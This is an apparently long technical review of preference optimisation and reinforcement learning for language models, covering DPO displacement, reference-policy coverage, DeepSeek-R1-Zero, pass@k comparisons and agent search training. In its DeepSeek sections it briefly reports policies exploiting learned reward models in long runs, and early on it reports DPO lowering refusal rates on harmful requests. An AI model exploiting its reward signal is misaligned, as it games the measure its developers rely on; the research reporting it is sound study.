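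In the most worrying test, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each harmful request from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% after the same training on its own responses. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of that probability went to responses that complied.

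These pairs came from the policy itself, so on-policy data did not prevent the failure. Training on responses written by various other models and labelled by people raised the probability of the preferred responses, and the refusal rate did not drop. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest similarity scores also solved the problem. Adding an imitation term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals too, but raised refusals less than filtering did. A clear contrast between the two responses mattered more here than which model had written them.

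### When both responses should lose probability

A preferred response is only the better of the two compared, and a good policy may need to favor another response over both. Suppose three answers cite one, two and three useful sources, and a policy gives each a third of the time. The data compare only the first two. If the policy learns to multiply an answer's relative odds by 20 for each extra source, the three probabilities become 0.2%, 4.8% and 95%. Both answers in the data become less likely, including the preferred one, while the best answer becomes more likely even though it appears in no comparison.

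*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The preference data compared 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely and the average preferred response less likely. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, so comparing two of them gave no information about the rest. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but regardless of their quality.

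A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of failure. It matters which responses gain probability, and that depends on what the starting model treats as similar. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may be harmless in many such cases.

### What the reference policy has to cover

Song and colleagues also prove that offline training needs more from the reference policy than online training does. Their condition for DPO, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response,

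$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

This condition is stricter than the coverage profile, which concerns only the responses of one good policy. A policy could put all its probability on any single response, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$.

A small example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability equally between two responses and never produces a third. The comparisons imply that the first should be one and a half times as likely as the second. Policies with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% or 6%, 4% and 90% both satisfy this. They have the same DPO loss because the third response never appears in the data. A KL penalty calculated on the policy's own samples would immediately reveal the difference. Reinforcement learning includes such a penalty, and Song and colleagues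 show that if the reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. Online training then needs good coverage only of policies within that distance.

Global coverage is impractical for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token responses, so $C$ would have to be at least that large. DPO often works anyway, because networks generalise from the responses in their training data to similar ones. The theorem identifies a risk with DPO that reinforcement learning avoids, but not how often the problem occurs.

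To test the idea, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on freshly sampled responses that needed no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate with GPT-4 as judge rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the modified version kept it at 8.09 and also did better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On summarisation, the method still had a lower win rate than PPO, so controlling the divergence probably accounts for only part of the advantage of online training.

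### The same comparisons, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the cleanest comparison of the two approaches in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss for both, IPO, which is closely related to DPO and works on pairs from any source. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled an initial set of pairs in place of human judges. In the offline runs, the policy trained directly on those pairs. In the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new responses that the policy wrote during training. Both approaches therefore started with the same information about preferences.

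Online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It also generally did better at the same distance from the starting policy. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

They then tested possible explanations. One was that the online runs trained on more varied responses, so the researchers saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This brought little improvement except on the chat task. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduced the online run exactly, and light shuffling did no harm. Policies seem to learn best from pairs close to what they would currently generate, so a pair from late in an online run may not suit a policy that is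 just starting to train.

Another possibility was that the offline responses weren't good enough. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs written by the final online policies, which were much stronger than the starting policy. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy. Widening the quality gap within each pair did not help either, but drawing at least one of the two responses from the starting policy did.

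Another experiment supports the idea that the downward push on rejected responses causes much of the trouble. When the researchers removed it and trained the policy only to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. But the original offline data still did worse on two of the three tasks tested, so the downward push doesn't explain the whole gap.

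In all of these runs, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already trained the starting policy on both responses in the original pairs. The offline data therefore matched the policy reasonably well at first, but offline training still fell behind. SFT can reduce the initial mismatch, but it can't prevent the mismatch that grows as the policy changes during training. The gap narrowed only slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

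Online training does not always clearly outperform offline training. According to Tang and colleagues, a study by Tajwar and colleagues from the same year found no clear gain when the responses with the highest reward-model scores already lay within the range of the offline data.

### Good responses or matching ones

More recently, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred responses matters most instead. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, ranked five responses to each prompt with a separate reward model, and built DPO datasets from different combinations of those responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

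| Preferred / rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the preferred response from low to best quality added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 3 points. In a further test, widening the quality gap within each pair while keeping the preferred responses identical added only about 1 point.

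Much of this improvement did not need comparisons. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses reached 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for a version of DPO that used the same preferred responses and took the rejected ones from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that, for small $\beta$, this version of DPO behaves much like SFT with a KL penalty. When the preferred responses are much better than the starting policy's own, much of what the policy learns from offline DPO may be imitation.

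On-policy data helped too, especially when the preferred responses were good. Mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. The experiments used shares of 10% and 20%, so they provide little evidence about training mainly on a policy's own responses.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, whose strong off-policy responses hardly helped. The starting models may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues began with a larger model that had already been fine-tuned on a broad mixture of public data. That model may have assigned much higher probability to other models' good answers than Tang and colleagues' 770-million-parameter policy did. Neither team varied the starting model enough to test this.

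The last row of the table shows that even weak pairs can help. The preferred responses there ranked fourth out of five, yet the UltraFeedback win rate doubled, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.8% to 79.3%. In the Open Assistant results, however, the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.5%. A "low" response ranked low among the five candidates, but it was not necessarily worse than what the starting model would have written.

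Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain how weak pairs can work. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the ratio between the distributions of preferred and rejected responses matters. Suppose the only relevant choice in a task is whether to check one's work, and that 60% of preferred responses, 40% of rejected responses and half of the reference policy's responses include a check. With $\beta=1$, the ratio multiplies the reference policy's odds of checking by 2.25, so the trained policy checks 69% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so the odds rise to more than 3,000 to 1 and the policy almost always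 checks.

When $\beta$ is below 1, Pan and colleagues' formula allows DPO to exceed the quality of the preferred responses, although they describe that quality as a ceiling. The trained policy can show a good trait far more consistently than the preferred responses did. It can also exaggerate a bad trait, such as padding, that is only slightly more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. Because the reference policy's probability remains a factor in the formula, weak pairs can strengthen a trait that the reference policy already shows to some degree but cannot add one that it lacks entirely.

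### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

Online training solves the policy's mismatch with the data by having the policy generate its own responses, but the reward model was usually trained on a fixed set of older ones. Tang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their smaller preference model by how often it agreed with the large model that stood in for human judges. This accuracy declined over the online run as the policy's responses moved away from the pairs the smaller model was trained on. The policy's win rate, as judged by the large model, rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Tang and colleagues think the declining accuracy partly explains the fall.

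The smaller preference model nevertheless judged the new responses more accurately than the trained policies did when the researchers used those policies as classifiers. The offline policies had learned to rank the original pairs with 60–70% accuracy, but this hardly predicted how well they wrote. Online policies ranked those pairs no better than chance, yet wrote better responses. A separate reward model gives the policy imperfect feedback on responses like its own, while DPO on fixed data mostly improves the policy's judgement of responses it may never write.

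The KL penalty limits the damage only if the reward model is accurate near the starting policy, and this is less likely when that policy is a base model. A reward model trained on finished chat replies has had few examples of the rambling or unfinished texts that a base model produces. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training, would reduce this mismatch but require more labelling.

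## Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

DPO did badly on base models in the Zephyr comparison, where the models learned from fixed responses that other models had written. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own samples, and several groups have applied it to base models without demonstrations first. It often works, which makes it the main counterexample to the claim that feedback training needs a supervised stage. The best-known case used checkable answers, and a later one used a reward model trained on human preferences.

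### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had processed 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The researchers left out the supervised stage because they suspected that imitating human solutions, which often omit checking and second thoughts, would limit what the model tried.

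They placed every question inside a short template describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons about it and then answers. The reasoning and the answer each go between a pair of tags. The template ends with the question and the assistant's name, so the natural continuation is a reply.

A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. It compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs. GRPO ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Every 400 steps, the current policy became the new reference policy, so the KL penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point for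 long.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one.

The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final 77.9%. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, a group of 16 responses would contain a correct answer about 93% of the time. The model probably solved some problems often and others almost never, but it was far from the one-in-a-million case in which search fails. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark, it began at about 55% and reached 90%. R1-Zero therefore shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a base model that already succeeds fairly often, but it doesn't show what happens to one that hardly ever succeeds.

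The model's style of reasoning changed more than one would expect from its starting accuracy. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although longer responses may account for part of that. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at about that time, which produced a jump in both length and accuracy and may have contributed to the surge in "wait".

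### Why R1 got supervised data anyway

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. It was also weak at tasks that its rewards did not cover. For the released model, R1, Guo and colleagues went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples before any reinforcement learning. The table compares the models on AIME, AlpacaEval 2, and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

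| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6% | 58.6% | – |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after its first supervised stage | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, finished | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was worse at following instructions than the base model it came from. Adding a few thousand demonstrations to the training raised instruction following above the base model's level and doubled the score on AlpacaEval 2.

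Those demonstrations came largely from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled its solutions, kept the ones that were correct and readable, and had another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a more natural style, with human annotators checking the results. They say they did this mainly to improve the product for users. The supervised stage passed on reasoning that reinforcement learning had already developed, in a form that people could read. This probably explains why the base model needed so few examples to reach 59% on AIME.

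The finished R1 was also trained partly on preferences, with a reward model built from 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. The researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the policy to exploit the reward model. R1-Zero had no preference rewards, so we can learn little about preference learning from its success.

### Starting models that were too weak

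Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses got longer, the models began to repeat themselves and didn't make good use of the extra reasoning. Training worked once the team moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and they concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

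Size can't be the whole explanation, because another of their runs succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, while the official instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. The team chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training text could not have included that model's output. The text could still have included many ordinary worked solutions, probably more than a general model's training text would.

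In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared model sizes more systematically, again using problems with checkable answers. They trained two base models from the same series, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, under the same settings. The larger model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200.

For weaker models, imitation can work better than reinforcement learning, even when reinforcement learning also works. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's outputs. Tang, Cao and colleagues also found that their smaller model did as well or better when it imitated solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

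### Rewards from a model of human preferences

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) provide the closest test for preferences in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They applied GRPO to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using about 7,500 requests from real users and a reward model trained on human preference data. In some runs they prompted the policy to plan its response before writing it, and in others to write only the response. In both cases the reward model scored only the response.

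They also ran versions that started with supervised training on about 6,000 responses written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main results are on WildBench, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. A score of −100 means much worse every time, 0 means about equal, and 100 means much better every time.

| Training | Llama | Llama with reasoning | Qwen | Qwen with reasoning |
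|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −87.6 | −88.2 | −65.8 | −68.4 |
| GRPO only | −4.8 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 22.2 |
| SFT only | −10.6 | −1.6 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.2 | 38.1 | 28.9 | 31.0 |

Llama's score rose from near the bottom of the scale to about the level of GPT-4's answers, without any training on demonstrations. GRPO alone also scored higher on this test than the supervised stage alone for both models.

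A graded reward probably made this possible, because it can rank eight responses to the same request even when all of them are bad. The reward model was probably trained on few texts as rambling as a base model's, but its rankings were good enough to get training started.

The quality of the reward model still matters a great deal. In runs that began after the supervised stage, replacing the reward model with a weaker one, ArmoRM, cut Llama's final score with reasoning from 38.1 to −5.9, below its score before GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues did not repeat this test from the base model.

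Llama trained by GRPO alone, with reasoning, also beat Meta's official instruct model on chat, even though Meta's model went through a much longer training process with more than 25 million examples. The GRPO model averaged 15.6 across WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and another chat test, against 10.1 for Meta's. But language models judge all three tests, and GRPO had trained the policy on the kind of quality that those judges score highly. Across all seven benchmarks, the instruct model had the higher average, 30.8 to 28.7. It was much better at general knowledge questions (70.0 against 56.2) and at following precise constraints (23.8 against 18.0). Qwen trained in the same way beat its official counterpart on both averages, though its lead on the seven-benchmark average was small, 36.4 to 35.0.

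The supervised stage still helped, especially for Llama. Adding it before GRPO raised the WildBench score with reasoning by 31 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen. In creative writing, Llama scored 49.0 after GRPO alone and 75.1 after the supervised stage alone. The demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so these gains reflect both having a supervised stage and imitating that model. Demonstrations by people, or by a model of similar strength, might have helped less.

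### The algorithm matters too

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried DPO from the base models, using pairs of the models' own responses ranked by the same reward model. With reasoning, Llama's WildBench score rose only from −88.2 to −68.9. Qwen improved much more, to −18.3, but still scored far below its GRPO result.

The policy generated the training responses itself, so a mismatch between the policy and the data can't explain Llama's poor result. But those responses were all generated before training began, while GRPO kept sampling from the policy as it improved and could build on each gain. The DPO runs also used a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh samples.

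PPO, which like GRPO draws new samples during training, raised Llama's score to 10.4 with reasoning, slightly better than GRPO, but left Qwen at −65.8, almost where it began. Qwen was the better starting model by every other measure here, so PPO probably failed on it because of a problem with that training run or its settings. Readers could easily mistake such a failure for evidence that a base model can't learn from preferences.

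### What the prompt prefix does

A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, or with the rest of a web page. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore used a prefix much like DeepSeek's, which announces a conversation between a user and an assistant and says where the response should go. Strictly, the starting policy is then the base model together with its prefix:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid c(x))$$

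where $c(x)$ is the prefix with the question $x$ filled in. This does part of the work of SFT without changing any parameters.

Suppose a base model attempts an answer in 2% of its continuations of a bare question and in 50% with a prefix, and a quarter of its attempts are correct. The prefix then raises its success rate from 0.5% to 12.5%, and the chance that a group of 16 responses contains a correct one from about 8% to 88%. A good prefix could therefore determine whether a run with a sparse reward makes any progress.

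The base models scored near −88 and −66 even with the prefix, so it did not make them good at chat. Asking for reasoning also made no useful difference before training, but after GRPO it raised WildBench scores by 12 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen. The prefix made the policy produce output that training could then improve.

Base models differ in how much they need a prompt template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more reliably with DeepSeek's template, while Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, attempting an answer every time. A model that tries to answer a question without a template has already learned part of what SFT usually teaches.

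The reward can also teach a base model to stop properly, which DPO alone failed to do, provided that the policy sometimes stops by chance. In an experiment on their smaller model, Tang, Cao and colleagues first rewarded only the tags around the reasoning, and the policy learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. When they also required tags around the answer and an end to the response right after them, the policy learned to stop.

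### What the base models had already read

The raw text used to train base models now contains much of what a supervised stage would teach. Guo and colleagues say that they trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also contained a large amount of mathematics and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning. In their account, this data allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

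Other developers add such material deliberately. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the instruction following and self-checking of Qwen2.5 base models to extensive synthetic data in their pre-training, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general. This is a problem for the wider literature because many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5. In tests by Clay and colleagues, random rewards helped a Qwen model but made OLMo 3 worse, which also suggests that results from one model family may not carry over to others.

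The results on WildBench fit this explanation. Qwen started higher than Llama and stayed ahead when both went straight to GRPO. With a supervised stage before GRPO, Llama overtook it. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already had more tuning towards such benchmarks, while Llama had more ability that training could still bring out. If so, about 6,000 demonstrations gave Llama much of what Qwen had picked up in pre-training. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Bhaskar and colleagues did not examine their training data.

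Models trained this way also show habits that nobody rewarded. R1-Zero's mixing of languages probably came from pre-training text that was mostly Chinese and English. The trillion-parameter Ring model wrote on a hard problem that it was having a "brain fart" and would "wing it", phrases that Tang, Cao and colleagues tentatively trace to internet forums. The rewards covered only answers and format, so these phrases must have come from the base model. Useful habits that appeared beside them, such as checking a result, may also have come from there, but reinforcement learning could have strengthened those because they help produce correct answers.

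Tang, Cao and colleagues call pre-trained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach. Their comparison of two model sizes can't establish this, because it doesn't vary the models' pre-training data. Bhaskar and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unclear how much of the improvement they report came from amplifying existing traits and how much from learning new ones.

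### Skipping the stage without skipping the competence

These runs all skipped a stage of training, but none started from a model that lacked the relevant skills. R1-Zero's base model could already solve some competition problems, and the two chat models had already been trained on a lot of explanation, advice and conversation. The runs show that a developer can go straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, on checkable answers or on preferences, if the base model is strong enough and the reward is informative enough, but not that feedback can replace whatever made the base model strong.

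Testing that would require control over the pre-training data. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI come closest to allowing this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) releases the full training data for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The data includes a special mixture, used in the last part of pre-training, that considerably improved benchmark scores. The report on the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), includes reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

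With open data of this kind, researchers could remove the instructions and worked solutions, replace them with the same amount of other text, and pre-train a second model. They would then train both models with identical reinforcement learning. If only the second model stalled, the missing examples would be the likely cause. Drawing more samples from it would show whether it had lost the ability entirely or only needed more attempts to succeed.

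## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model greatly raised its single-attempt scores. The model may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers distinguish between these explanations by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training.

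### Pass@k and crossing curves

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50%.

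Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Trained | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far ahead on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. Many researchers read such a crossing as sharpening, meaning that training concentrated probability on solutions the base model already had and lost others. A trained model that stayed ahead at large $k$ would be evidence of expansion. In this example training made no new problems solvable, but the averages alone can't show that, because the curves would also cross if the trained model had lost five problems and gained one.

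### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared starting models with versions trained on checkable answers, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested models for coding and for mathematics with pictures. The largest $k$, the number of answers sampled per problem, was 128 on most of the bigger mathematics sets and 1,024 on small sets of competition problems.

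The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

By contrast, when DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, a stronger model, the resulting model stayed well above its base at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training, called distillation, can add reasoning patterns, whereas reinforcement learning only selects among existing ones. But much of R1's own reasoning came from reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. The comparison shows that a small model can learn solutions it would rarely have sampled, but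 it does not settle where such solutions can come from originally.

The detailed results are also less one-sided than the headline result. This table shows how Qwen2.5-7B performed during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. It was tested on 821 similar problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
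| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had improved greatly, but pass@256 had barely changed, with the trained model slightly behind the base model on one set and slightly ahead on the other. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried beat the base model at $k=256$ on MATH-500, but by no more than 1.2 points. Later in training, pass@1 rose slowly while pass@256 clearly fell. This matches the theory of coverage collapse, in which the expected reward keeps rising while some good responses become rarer.

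A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although it might have been expected to preserve the base model's range. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little.

### Longer training and hidden gains

According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite position, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of its base. Longer training can't be enough by itself, since it made things worse in the runs by Yue and colleagues. The choice of problems and the controls on drift from the base model probably matter too.

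*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shares four authors with *ProRL* but reports less optimistic results. It counts the questions that gained or lost a verified correct answer after training. Some questions gained one, but across whole benchmarks the losses outnumbered the gains. In some models, token choices became more varied on average while final answers became less varied, which suggests that a model can write in more varied ways and still settle on the same few answers.

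*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, but overall pass@256 didn't show this because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When updates came only from problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates from problems that the model solved more often could lower pass@256.

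Two other papers describe a similar trade-off. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems can widen the range of problems a model can solve but makes it forget easier ones. On tasks unlike the training data, where the model forgets little, pass@k can rise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur among problems the base model solves only occasionally, and that most of the benefit of its proposed remedy comes from keeping those problems solvable. Its evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

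These studies make it hard to defend the general claim that reinforcement learning doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve. Given a fixed number of attempts, a model solves some new problems after ordinary training, but it often fails on a larger number that it could solve before.

### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to shift that balance by training on problems at the edge of a model's range. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find that edge. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems near or beyond the edge. Finally, they applied GRPO to problems whose difficulty was chosen to suit the model.

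They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, against a fall of 0.5 points with plain reinforcement learning. Averaging their results over the three tests for each model shows how much that small fall conceals:

| Starting model | Change in pass@256, plain | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
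| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |

Plain reinforcement learning widened Qwen3-8B's range by 14 points and narrowed Llama's by 15. Two researchers who each studied only one of these models would have confidently drawn opposite conclusions about what reinforcement learning does.

The curriculum result is harder to attribute because Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions and reinforcement learning separately. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model expands the range, so the gain may come mostly from a few dozen demonstrations. If so, it resembles the cases in which a short supervised stage made later preference learning work.

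Some of the gain could also come from changes in format. The DeepSeek model in the table had already learned to reason at length, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 in a single attempt, compared with 17.7% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. A score that low suggests that many of its answers hit the length limit or ended in a form the checker could not parse.

### Agents that look things up

The results so far concern models that answer without help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that can search a small collection of documents. They extended the measure to pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to $T$ rounds of searching. $T$ matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, because the model must find the director's name before it can search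 for the nationality. One round of searching is not enough, however many attempts the model makes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and, separately, fine-tuned it on correct search sequences for the same questions. Half the questions needed two independent searches to compare two things. The rest were "bridge" questions like the one about the director, where the second search depends on the first. They used mathematics problems without tools as a control. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching on the two search tasks.

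| Test | Before | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On the bridge questions, the starting model was slightly ahead with one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model led by 4 points with 64 attempts. Usually the trained model leads with one attempt and the starting model overtakes it with many. Zhai and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities when a task requires chained searches.

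The counts are too small to support that conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Pooling the two search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so some expansion is likely. But the comparison questions gained exactly as much as the bridge questions, which counts against the idea that chaining is what matters. The mathematics problems, which were not used in training, show that several problems can be gained or lost without any overall improvement.

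The contrast with imitation is stronger. The reinforcement learning model solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the reverse happened only once. The fine-tuned model had also become much less varied, writing about 15 different sequences of searches per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 after reinforcement learning. Demonstrations widened a model's range in the distillation result, but they can also replace a varied set of strategies with a narrow one.

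Zhai and colleagues attribute the expansion to reweighting. In their account, training makes the agent more likely to use the existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer, and it mainly improves how the agent uses the documents it finds. So the same training run expands the set of questions the agent solves while sharpening its choice among strategies it already had.

### What changes inside the model

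Another approach is to look for new internal features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active features at a time, many of which people can interpret. Separate autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so features from one trained before reinforcement learning can't be directly compared with features from one trained after. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activity pooled from the base model and all the later checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

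600 steps of GRPO changed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct little, mostly near the output. The features that grew responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, mathematical notation and the start of a new step. Some of the features that shrank responded to the objects and units in the problem.

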